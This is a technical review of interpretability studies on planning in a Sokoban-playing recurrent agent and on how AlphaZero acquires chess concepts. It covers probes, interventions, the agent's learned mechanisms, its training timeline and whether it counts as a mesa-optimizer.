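The arrow on box A's square points down because the agent first pushes A down to clear the corridor. After that push, the label on the same square changes to right, for the push that puts A on target 1. Each square holds only one entry, so the map at the start leaves out that last push. It also doesn't show that the agent must deal with box B before it returns to A.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent represents when it will take each action. They trained probes on the whole memory grid to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as a one-square probe, yet they beat a probe on the raw board by only a modest margin. The agent seems to represent where it will walk and push much more clearly than when. Such a representation is looser than the sequence of actions in their definition of a plan, although the order is usually easy to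 recover by following the arrows until two paths cross.

The researchers can assign the correct labels only after the level ends. If an agent is about to ruin the small level by pushing A straight onto target 1, the correct label for A's square is "right", and a probe that decodes "right" from the agent's memory is counted as correct.

### How accurately the probes read the plan

On most squares the answer is "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading. If 90% of squares had that label, a probe that always answered "never" would be right 90% of the time without finding a single planned move. Bush and colleagues use macro F1 instead. For each label *k*, let *P*ₖ be the share of the probe's *k* answers that are correct and *R*ₖ the share of true *k* squares that it finds. Then

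F1ₖ = 2*P*ₖ*R*ₖ / (*P*ₖ + *R*ₖ),

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five labels. The probe that always answers "never" would score about 0.95 on that label and zero on the other four, for a macro F1 of 0.19.

The smallest probe, 1×1, uses only the agent's memory at the square it labels. A 3×3 probe also uses the memory at the eight squares around that square. Both were trained on 3,000 levels played by the fully trained agent and tested on another 1,000. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues report for each label.

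| Input to the probe | Agent Approach, 1×1 | Agent Approach, 3×3 | Box Push, 1×1 | Box Push, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Memory, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Memory, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Memory, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Including neighbouring squares in the input improves the raw-board probes a great deal but the memory probes only a little, so the memory stores each square's entry mostly at the matching position.

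The comparison with the 1×1 baseline makes the network look better than it should. A single square of the raw board can be in only seven states (wall, floor, empty target and so on), so the baseline probe amounts to a table with seven entries, and it never predicts "up", "down" or "left". The network's memory at one square already contains information from across the board, so the network could beat this table simply by collecting nearby features. Against the 3×3 baseline the gap is smaller but still large, at 0.94 to 0.52 for boxes in the third layer. An untrained DRC would be a fairer comparison, since it gathers information from the same region without having learned anything, and early checkpoints are close to untrained.

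Taufeeque and colleagues applied this kind of probe to their own DRC(3,3) and also found a plan, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

### How a plan grows within a level

Plans can "emerge" on two timescales. Within a level, the agent forms a plan in its memory over a few ticks while its weights stay fixed. Over millions of training steps, the weights change, and so does the network's ability to form plans. Most of the detailed evidence from Bush and colleagues concerns the first process, in the trained agent.

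When the box routes are decoded tick by tick, in levels designed to make the process easy to see, some start at a box and lengthen square by square towards a target, while others start at a target and lengthen backwards. In one level, a route grows back from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks until it reaches a box. In another, a route growing forward from a box meets one growing back from a target. Several routes often lengthen during the same tick, which a convolutional network can do easily because it applies the same filter everywhere at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces both directions of growth to particular weights.

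Bush and colleagues call this pattern parallelized bidirectional search. It suits Sokoban because boxes and targets are obvious places to start a search. The pattern may depend more on the puzzle than on the network, since they report in their conference slides that a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game with food and ghosts, plans only forwards.

The network also replaces routes that will not work. In one level, the first decoded plan sends a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would fit, but it would block the corridor, so the agent could not get behind it to push it further or reach the other box beyond. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. A rule about adjacent walls could not easily produce this correction, because the box itself blocks the agent's path. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target for three ticks. One box can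 reach only that target, and over the next two ticks the other box's route moves elsewhere.

These cases are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans. The researchers hand-picked five examples of each pattern, so the cases show that such corrections happen but not how often. In a harder test, the researchers changed the board partway through a level. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shorter route in three of five. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. If so, it plans only until it has a workable route, which is a weaker form of evaluation than comparing routes to find the best one.

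The plans also become more accurate with time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five thinking steps in 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and scored the decoded plan after each tick. Macro F1 rose for both concepts in every layer. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* argues that an agent recalling stored responses would have no particular reason to improve like this. However, the score compares each plan with what the agent does after the wait, and the agent acts on the last version, so the score would rise somewhat even if the plan merely drifted without improving.

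A test with corridors of different lengths gets around this problem by counting levels solved. Bush and colleagues used 80 levels of each length, all with the same trap as the small level above. The agent solved at least half of them with the following amounts of thinking:

| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

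The network takes about one more thinking step, or three ticks, for every four squares added to the corridor. This timing alone does not prove that the network extends a route, because a simple signal that the corridor must stay open would also take longer to travel down a longer corridor. But in the 14-square levels that Bush and colleagues examined, the decoded path grows back from the far box. When it reaches the mouth of the corridor, the plan for the near box changes from blocking the entrance to moving aside.

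### Writing a different plan into the finished agent

To test whether the decoded plan guides the agent, Bush and colleagues altered it in two sets of 200 levels. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are next to their targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route.

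In the intervention, the researchers add the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at each square of the short route at every step. They also add the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box has set off along it. An intervention counts as a success only if the agent then solves the whole level by the long route. The control runs use random vectors of similar size.

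| Layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Some of them probably happen to disrupt the memory along the short route enough that the agent takes the long one, which is the only other route in the level. The last figure in the table is therefore the most convincing. In the third layer, random vectors almost never redirect a box, while the probe's vectors do so four times out of five. In the first layer, the probe's advantage for boxes is only 25 points.

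For boxes, the 1×1 probe decodes the plan best in layer 2, but intervening to change the plan works best in layer 3. When the researchers wrote in only the new direction and left out the "never" vectors, the success rate fell much more for interventions on the agent's path than for those on box routes. They infer that the network chooses its own path largely by avoiding squares marked "never", whereas directions matter more for boxes.

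Another experiment links the plan to the benefit of thinking time. Without thinking steps, the agent solves none of a separate set of 200 corridor levels, but with them it solves the vast majority. Bush and colleagues skipped the thinking steps and wrote part of their expected result into the agent's memory. They marked either the mouth of the corridor as a square the agent would step onto, or the near box as one to be pushed out of the way. In layer 2, marking the agent's path worked well, while marking the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the path. This fits the idea that the network detects the conflict around layer 2 and then revises the box's route in layer 3.

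This is good evidence that the fully trained agent benefits from thinking because thinking changes its plan. The study lacks such evidence for earlier points in training, because Bush and colleagues made all these interventions on fully trained agents.

### The first 50 million steps of training

To study how plans emerged during training, the researchers used checkpoints saved every million steps over the first fifth of the run. For each checkpoint, they trained new probes on 1,000 levels played by that version of the agent and tested them on another 500. They measured how accurately the probes decoded each concept. They also measured plan refinement, which is how much that accuracy rose from the first to the last of the 15 ticks in five thinking steps. Finally, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with the thinking steps but not without them.

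Both concepts became decodable mostly at the start of training. At 50 million steps the probes scored somewhat lower than on the finished agent, so the remaining 200 million steps improved the plans only slightly. Plan refinement also appeared early. Checkpoints with more accurate probes tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think. Bush and colleagues describe this correlation as strong, and it held in every layer. Checkpoints with more plan refinement also tended to benefit more from thinking.

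These results show that all the changes happened in the same period, but not in what order. Bush and colleagues report no correlation coefficient and no starting step for any of the changes. They show the scores for individual checkpoints only as points on plots of the benefit of thinking against probe accuracy or refinement, and these plots don't indicate the order of the checkpoints. They also don't say whether the agent's path or the box routes became decodable first. In the finished agent, mistakes are much rarer in the box routes, and Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans these first and then fits the agent's movements around them, but it may not have learned them in that order.

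The paper does not explicitly state the order in which decodable plans and the benefit from thinking time emerge. It does remark that the agent benefits reliably from thinking only once its final-layer plans are sufficiently well formed, which suggests that the plans come first. But the analysis used only medium levels, which can hide earlier benefits on easier levels, as they can for the planning effect.

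They did not measure when forward and backward planning each emerged, either. Every example of a route growing from a box or a target comes from the finished agent, and the checkpoint scores average over all squares of the board. The same checkpoints could be used to separate the two, by scoring squares near boxes and squares near targets separately during the first few ticks. If the network learned to extend routes forward first, accuracy near the boxes should rise earlier in training than accuracy near the targets.

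A later project on the same agent does not fill these gaps. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of language-model agents the trained Sokoban network and asked them to find out whether it planned. Chung also worked on the original study. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original study's 11 main findings. They did best at decoding future moves but did not discover that the network plans in both directions. The agents had only one trained checkpoint, so they could not study how planning developed. Their success lends some support to the probe results, though the language models may have been trained on the published paper.

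### Why the correlation is weak evidence

Bush and colleagues take the shared timing as a sign that the agent uses the decoded plans to benefit from thinking. In the finished agent, the interventions support that conclusion well. The correlation adds less than it seems to, because almost everything about the agent improves during its first 50 million steps. If general skill *s*(*t*) raises both probe accuracy and the benefit of thinking, then

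accuracy(*t*) = *a* + *b* · *s*(*t*),  benefit(*t*) = *c* + *d* · *s*(*t*),

and with *b* and *d* both positive the two will correlate perfectly even if neither affects the other. Having 50 checkpoints helps little, since they all come from one run and each closely resembles the one before.

Probe accuracy could rise with skill even without planning, because skilled play is easier to predict. A beginner that has trapped a box may wander at random until the time limit, and nothing in its memory could predict those moves far ahead. A competent agent heads for a box and pushes it to a target, which is easier to predict from any good description of the board. Training a probe on the raw board, using each checkpoint's own games, would show how much of the rise comes from more predictable behaviour.

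The measure of benefit has a similar weakness. In their appendix, Bush and colleagues describe it as the number of levels that the agent fails by default but solves with thinking steps. This leaves out levels that thinking makes the agent fail, which the planning effect of Taufeeque and colleagues subtracts. Suppose that thinking did nothing except give the agent a second, independent attempt. With an average solve rate of *p*, the count on 1,000 levels could then reach

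1,000 × *p*(1 − *p*).

That is about 20 levels at a solve rate of 2%, and 210 at 30%. The true number would be lower, since levels differ in difficulty and two attempts by the same agent are rarely independent. But the count could still grow substantially as the agent improved, even if thinking became no more useful.

Plan refinement is a more specific measure of planning than probe accuracy, because an agent that chose its moves by fixed rules could be easy to predict from the first tick and show no gain afterwards. But measuring from the first tick is questionable, because the agent never acts after a single tick and the probes were trained on memory states at the end of each three-tick step. Some of the gain from the first tick to the fifteenth may come from the memory settling into a state that the probe can decode. Measuring from the third tick would isolate what the thinking steps add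 to an ordinary first move.

One could also compare checkpoints from several runs that solve the same share of levels but differ in how well their plans can be decoded. If the agents with more decodable plans still gained more from thinking, general skill could not explain the difference. Repeating the Agent-Shortcut intervention at each checkpoint would be a more direct test.

The timing roughly agrees with the longer run by Taufeeque and colleagues, where most of the planning effect appeared within 70 million steps, but the number of weight updates was very different. If Bush and colleagues' batches of 16 were sequences of 20 steps each, they updated the weights about every 320 steps, or about 156,000 times in 50 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had received about 13,700 updates by 70 million steps. If both figures are right, the appearance of planning may depend more on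 how many positions the agent has experienced than on how many times its weights have been updated. This is only a possibility, because the comparison uses one run from each study, and the runs had different batch sizes, learning rates and step penalties.

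## How the planning machinery forms in the Sokoban network's weights

Bush and colleagues' probes allow only one entry per square, so they cannot show both pushes when the agent pushes box A off its starting square twice in the small corridor level, first down and later right. A DRC's memory has room for both. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineer the DRC(3,3) they had trained for two billion steps. They find that it stores its plan in what they call path channels. Each channel has a direction, and a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box off that square in that direction. Similar channels mark the agent's own steps.

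Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover 10 to 50 steps ahead. The longer range agrees with Taufeeque and colleagues' finding that the plan predicts actions about 50 steps in advance. At A's square, a short-term channel could hold "down" while a long-term channel holds "right".

The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. The researchers labelled 20 of them as path channels for boxes and 18 as channels for the agent's movement. Another 29 mix several directions, 8 mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning. To check the labels, the researchers predicted each channel's activation from the current board and the moves still to come. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 when they used the board alone. This suggests that the labels do reflect future moves, but only approximately.

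To test how much the network depends on these channels, the researchers also replaced activations with values from what they call a single-step cache, which appears to remove whatever a channel had carried over from earlier steps. Replacing 59 planning channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Some of this difference could come from the planning group being larger, but replacing a random 37 of the 59 planning channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

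The other channels may still be necessary despite the 10.5% figure. The channel counts suggest that they include eight channels that pick out the agent's next move, without which it could not act. The network can probably recompute their contents at every step, but it benefits from keeping a half-finished route.

### From a box and a target to a complete route

Take a channel for pushes to the right, and let *r*(*s*) be its activation at square *s*, with *s* − 1 the square to the left and *s* + 1 the square to the right. Without the gates and the division into layers, one update looks roughly like this:

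*r*(*s*, new) = *e*(*s*) + *a* · *r*(*s* − 1) + *b* · *r*(*s* + 1) + *turns* − *rivals*.

The term *e*(*s*) comes from the encoder and starts the path. Because the encoder contains only linear operations, the researchers could multiply its filters and the next set of weights into a single filter and inspect it. For a "right" channel, this filter activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. The network therefore begins with short fragments at both ends of a possible route.

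The weights *a* and *b* belong to convolutional filters called plan extension kernels. The weight *a* extends a path forward from a box, so "right" at one square produces "right" at the next. The weight *b* extends a path backward from a target. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. These turn kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually continues straight until something stops it.

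Negative contributions from the encoder and from channels that mark targets stop the kernels from extending a path through its target and into the wall beyond. Together, the extension and stopping weights encode two of Sokoban's rules, that a pushed box moves one square and that it cannot enter a wall. The researchers call this a transition model, although the network never produces a picture of the next board.

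Each kernel covers 3×3 squares, so a path can grow by only one square each time the network applies a kernel. On a 20×20 level, paths extended 7 to 10 squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps. Each end grew by about two squares per step, so the gap between them closed by about four. In the corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, one thinking step also made up for about four extra squares. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two groups trained separate networks and the corridor test measured success rather than path length.

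The network then turns the box's route into steps for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so one kernel copies "down" from a box channel to an agent channel and shifts it up by one square. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box. Four other channels isolate the next move, and another four spread that move across the whole grid, where the output layer reads it. After the agent moves, the encoder's response to its new position cancels the part of the plan the agent just carried out.

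### Dead ends and competing routes

A path that grows one square at a time can run into a dead end. In one example on a 20×20 level, the network extends a route backward from the target and reaches a junction where the path could go straight or turn. The kernel for going straight is stronger, so the path goes up the board, hits a wall, turns, and hits a second wall.

At that wall, the network's output gate, which can range from −1 to 1 in this DRC, becomes strongly negative. The extension kernels spread negative activations just as they spread positive ones. The forward kernel therefore carries the negative value back along the path the backward kernel had built, weakening it as far as the junction. The other branch, which leads to the box, can then become active. The researchers call this backtracking. When they forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the path did not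 retreat, and the network drew a route straight through the wall.

They repeated the intervention on cases from 512 levels. In each case, part of a plan had lost more than half its activation in one step, after a neighbouring square became negative. Making that neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also carrying negative values for other reasons, including heuristics that prevent deadlocks. The finished network therefore seems to use rules of thumb alongside its planning. The test shows that negative values cause many of these retreats, but it doesn't measure how often a retreat determines whether the network solves a level.

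Two workable routes can also compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term path channels for different directions inhibit one another, so a small advantage grows until one direction suppresses the rest. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. Both were about equally active at first, but the slightly stronger one shut off the other within the first two steps. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

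Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so a plan can hold two pushes from the same square. While the short-term channel for the first push is active, it blocks the second push from entering the short-term channels. Once the agent has made the first push, the long-term channel can pass the second to the short-term channels. In the corridor level, the long-term channel could hold "right" at A's square until the agent had pushed the box down.

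### When the winner-takes-all weights appear

An appendix to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tracks the winner-takes-all weights through training. They are near zero until 10 million environment steps, go through a transition between 10 and 19 million, and then strengthen slowly up to 2,000 million. The transition takes less than half a percent of the run but spans about 1,760 weight updates, at 5,120 environment steps per update.

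The winner-takes-all weights formed early in the period when most of the planning effect appeared, which ended at about 70 million steps. This timing does not show that the weights caused the effect, or even that they formed first, because Taufeeque and colleagues do not report when the effect began. If this network learned about as fast as the DRC(3,3) of Guez and colleagues, it became competent on easy levels at about the time these weights formed.

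The measure behind the timeline compares two weights:

score = (*self* − *cross*) / (|*self*| + |*cross*|).

Here *self* is the weight by which a direction supports itself, and *cross* is the weight by which it affects a competing direction. Winner-takes-all requires a positive *self* and a negative *cross*. Some invented values show how the score behaves:

| *self* | *cross* | Calculation | Score |
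|---|---|---|---|
| +0.002 | +0.002 | 0 / 0.004 | 0 |
| +0.002 | +0.001 | 0.001 / 0.003 | +0.33 |
| +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.003 / 0.003 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 / 0.7 | +1 |

When the two weights in a pair have opposite signs, the score depends only on which one is positive. Weights of +0.002 and −0.001 therefore score the same as weights of +0.5 and −0.2, although the smaller weights would hardly suppress anything. The score can also jump from 0 to +1 while the weights change smoothly by only a few thousandths. A pair at +1 cannot score any higher, however much its weights grow, so any later rise in an average score must come from other pairs.

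For this reason, the transition between 10 and 19 million steps is better evidence of when the weights acquired the right pattern of signs than of when the mechanism began to work. Plotting *self* and *cross* separately would show when the weights became large. Repeating the two-route experiment at successive checkpoints would be a more direct test. If setting the weights between directions to zero changed nothing at 19 million steps but left both routes active at 50 million, the mechanism would have started to work between those two checkpoints.

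The researchers appear to have labelled the channels in the finished network and then followed the same channels back to earlier checkpoints. But a channel that ends up marking pushes to the right may have had another role at five million steps, when a different channel may have marked those pushes. A low early score could therefore mean that the network had no competition between directions, or that the competition took place in other channels. Relabelling the channels at each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities. This would take some work because the researchers checked all 96 channels by eye, and automated methods such as pruning and sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into simpler features) did not work well for them.

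### Whether the parts could have formed one at a time

According to the appendix, the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases. The appendix gives numbers only for the winner-takes-all kernels, so the interval between the phases is unknown.

The interval matters because Hubinger and colleagues raised the concern that a search algorithm might need most of its machinery before any of it improved performance. In this network, each part could plausibly have helped by itself. Extension kernels without competition could still find the route on a level with only one sensible option. Competition without long paths could at least stop the agent from wavering between two next moves. Removing one mechanism at a time from the finished network and measuring the solve rate over thousands of levels would give a first indication of whether each part helps alone. However,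 removing a mechanism might lower the solve rate more in a network that has learned to use both than never having had it would in a younger network.

The extension kernels could also have become useful gradually, because their strength limits how far a path can reach. On large levels, the trained network's paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, whereas the original network failed on those larger than 15×15. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

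A simple model shows what this could mean for training. Suppose that activation shrinks by a factor *g* with each square, and that a path stops being useful when it falls to a tenth of its starting strength. Its reach in squares is then

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(*g*).

This gives about 3 squares for *g* = 0.5, 10 for *g* = 0.8 and 22 for *g* = 0.9. If training strengthened the kernels steadily, plans would lengthen slowly at first and then faster, without any abrupt change in the weights. Researchers could check this by measuring how far a path extends along an empty corridor at each checkpoint.

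Taufeeque and colleagues also found this mechanism in the finished networks from four other random seeds. This is much better evidence than a single network that training a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban tends to produce the mechanism. It is weaker evidence of how the mechanism forms, since the five networks could have developed its parts at different times or in a different order.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

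*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* presents the network as proof of the existence of an agentic mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned optimizer that pursues a goal. The same group, Taufeeque and colleagues, had already called the network a mesa-optimizer in their 2024 post on pacing, when their evidence was mostly behavioural. One reader asked for evidence of an internal search, and another doubted that the agent would behave like a utility maximizer.

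The later work provides much more evidence of search. The network extends several possible paths, abandons some at walls and suppresses others when they compete. The group had earlier doubted that the network searched because they had found no comparison between plans. The winner-takes-all weights do make a comparison, but between directions at a single square rather than between complete solutions.

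Optimization also requires a standard for choosing between plans. The researchers argue that the path activations serve as a learned value function, an estimate of future reward. Evidence for or against a path raises or lowers its activations, and these changes spread along the path. The network then chooses the path with the strongest activations. If they are right, the same numbers represent both the plan and its value, which could explain why the group's earlier probe failed to find a separate value for each plan.

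However, these activations do not reflect the reward's penalty for each step, because the path channels do not seem to record how long a route is. The researchers tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route because its last stretch reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

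The network therefore favours a route that connects early and strongly. In ordinary play this is usually the shortest route, since every path grows at about the same speed. The researchers regard the mismatch with the training reward as benign, but it is a small, concrete case of the divergence that worried Hubinger and colleagues. The network's standard for choosing routes agrees with the reward in normal conditions but departs from it in an artificial one.

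Whether this makes the network a mesa-optimizer depends on how strictly one reads the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented. In their slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer more loosely, as an AI that optimizes a goal and is itself the product of an optimizer, but even then they say they can identify only "sort of a value function". The evidence that the network plans is strong, because it forms routes, drops those that fail and acts on the one that remains. There is weaker evidence for an explicit objective, since the preference for routes that connect boxes to targets may exist only in the way activation spreads, without a separate representation of a goal that the network checks its plans against.

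One could test this by writing a false target into the channels that mark targets. If the network then planned and followed a route to an empty square, those channels would hold a goal that researchers can change without changing the planning process. If only the first part of a path changed, the goal would be harder to separate from the rest of the mechanism.

The account also leaves some of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to which plan is better. The agent may also push one box part of the way, work on another and then return to the first to save steps, and the researchers cannot say how or when it decides to switch. The corridor level requires such a switch, from A to B and back. The known mechanisms explain how the network could plan each box's route, but not how it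 orders the pushes correctly.

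## The order in which AlphaZero acquires human chess concepts

Unlike the Sokoban agents, AlphaZero learns from games that it plays against itself with the help of a search. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed its network from random weights to the end of training to find out when it came to represent concepts that human players use. For this analysis, they examined only what the network computes in a single pass, without the search. A shorter version with some new results appeared in a journal under the same title in 2022.

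The network has 20 blocks, each with two convolutional layers. It trained for a million steps. Each step is one weight update on a batch of 4,096 positions, so these steps are not comparable with the environment steps in the Sokoban studies.

### Measuring one concept at every block and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with a hand-written evaluation function, and wrote another 116 themselves. Some concepts are yes-or-no, such as whether the side to move is in check, and others are quantities, such as how freely the pieces can move.

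Material balance is one of the simplest human chess concepts. It is the total value of a player's pieces minus that of the opponent's pieces, where a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. For example, a player with a rook, a bishop and five pawns (13 points) has a balance of +2 against a rook, a knight and three pawns (11 points).

The researchers computed each concept for positions from 100,000 human games. For each block they trained a probe on up to 100,000 of these positions to predict the concept's value *c* from the block's 16,384 activations *z*. The probe's weights *w* and constant *b* minimise

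mean of (*w* · *z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(Σ|*w*ᵢ| + |*b*|).

The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the block. Its score on 30,000 new positions is

*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average).

A probe that always guesses the average balance scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of yes and no examples and computed the score as 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing also scores 0. Repeating this for every block and many checkpoints gives a grid of scores for each concept. The researchers call this grid a what–when–where plot because it shows what the network represents, when in training and at which depth.

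A rising score in these plots means that a concept has become easy to read from a few activations, even if the input already contained the information. For example, a probe can read each side's total material from the raw input and from any block at any stage of training, but the balance between the two sides becomes decodable only after training, and more so in later blocks. The raw input lists every piece, so a linear probe could compute the balance from it exactly. That would take 608 weights, one for each square on which each kind of piece can stand, and the penalty discourages a probe from using so many. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the trained network represents the balance compactly.

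These scores avoid one weakness of the Sokoban probes, whose scores could rise merely because the agent had become more predictable. A chess concept depends only on the position, and every checkpoint is tested on the same positions, so any rise must come from a change in the network.

The positions used to probe AlphaZero come from human games. Early in training, the network has learned from games between nearly random players, so positions from competent play may be unfamiliar to it. Some of the rise in probe accuracy could therefore occur because self-play becomes more like human chess. Probing the same checkpoints on positions from AlphaZero's own games would show how much.

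### From material to opening theory

To relate these concepts to the network's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the output of the value head from a handful of them:

predicted value = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*).

The tanh function keeps the result between −1, a certain loss, and 1, a certain win. When the concepts are differences in piece counts, the weights show how much the network values each type of piece relative to the others. For example, if a pawn had a weight of 0.2 and a knight 0.6, an extra knight would be worth three extra pawns. A second version of the regression uses six broader concepts from Stockfish, scaled so that their weights are comparable.

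Together with the probes and the policy head's choice of openings, these regressions give the following timeline.

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first have a detectable weight in the value prediction |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility have a detectable weight |
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The network learns most of the importance of material |
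| 25,000 to 60,000 | The policy head adopts standard openings |
| Around 32,000 | Many concepts become much easier to decode; the weights of king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially |
| 128,000 | Piece values approach those in chess textbooks |
| Up to 1,000,000 | Opening preferences continue to change gradually |

The first two rows depend on a test of statistical significance, which a weight can pass while it is still tiny. In the 2021 version, AlphaZero first uses material at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Both versions place material before king safety and mobility, but they differ on space, which has a low weight and emerges late in the 2021 version.

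Correlations between concepts may contribute to such differences. A player with more space usually has more mobile pieces, so the regression can shift weight from one concept to the other and still predict almost equally well. The size of the weights is also hard to interpret on its own. As the value head becomes more confident, its outputs move towards −1 and 1, which increases the weights even if the concepts keep the same relative importance.

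The change in openings is the most sudden. At the start, the policy head spreads probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, about 4.32 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 20). This changes little for 25,000 steps. Then the two most popular human openings, moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn forward two squares, quickly gain probability. The king's pawn move becomes established within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. The combined probability of Black's four most common replies to it rises from 20% to 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. By the end of training, uncertainty about the first move has fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about seven moves.

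McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network first has to learn enough about material and mobility to recognise a good opening. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it by, for example, holding back what the network learns about material. They also point out that the starting point depends on how often they updated the copy of the network that generated the self-play games, which was every 1,000 steps. They rule out the random games that initially filled the training buffer as the cause of the delay, because those games would have run out within about 250 steps.

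The probes' scores rise more gradually than "around 32,000 steps" suggests. The steps that the researchers single out for concepts mostly double each time: 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000. A rise between 16,000 and 64,000 steps would cover only two of these intervals but 48,000 weight updates, over three times as many as Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC received while most of its planning effect appeared. Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all its other concepts, becomes steadily easier to decode from about 16,000 steps to 128,000, then levels off. The levelling off may be partly due to the learning rate, which dropped to a tenth of its initial value at 100,000 steps.

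AlphaZero learned king safety more slowly than material, according to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper. He compared games between successive versions before seeing the other results. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated exchanges and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000. Between 32,000 and 128,000 steps, he saw AlphaZero improve mainly at judging which attacks on the king would succeed.

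Other concepts never become easy to decode, particularly several that concern pawns. A few become easier to decode and then harder again. For example, Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the piece count for the position, becomes harder to decode from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps. The network may combine this information with other features and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A drop in a probe's score is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost a concept.

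AlphaZero seems to acquire chess concepts in the same broad order across training runs. The researchers repeated the probing on a second run and got very similar results, and the 2022 version of the value regression covers three runs. But three or four runs of one design is a small sample, and some details vary greatly between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave one standard reply about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as much. Other researchers cannot use the original networks to extend the comparison because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's weights.

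### Concepts that involve the next move

Material describes the current board, while three of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues highlight concern what a player could do next: whether the side to move can capture the enemy queen, whether it is in check, and whether the opponent threatens mate. They define a mate threat as a position in which the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were the opponent's turn.

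All three become decodable with training, and the scores for queen captures and mate threats are high. The text reports only a general rise around 32,000 steps, with no separate starting step for any of them, so it is unclear how far they lag behind static concepts. They differ more clearly in depth. Most concepts reach their best score by about the tenth block, but the score for mate threats keeps rising through the whole network.

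The 2021 version concludes that the network itself performs at least a single-move look-ahead, and the 2022 version that it "arguably" encodes some one-step planning. Both go further than the probes can support. Suppose that White's king stands on its back row behind three unmoved pawns, and a black rook has a clear path to that row. If no white piece can capture the rook or block its check, Black threatens mate. A network could detect this in two ways:

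- It could work out that the rook can reach the back row, that it would attack the king from there, and that every escape square is blocked or attacked.
- It could recognise a familiar pattern: a king shut in by its own pawns, an open line and an unguarded back row.

A probe would give a positive result whether the network worked out the consequences of a move or used a heuristic, such as recognizing a familiar mating pattern. The two methods would give different results in positions with the pattern but no mate, for example because a distant bishop guards the square that the rook needs. Ordinary games may contain too few such positions to affect the probe's score much.

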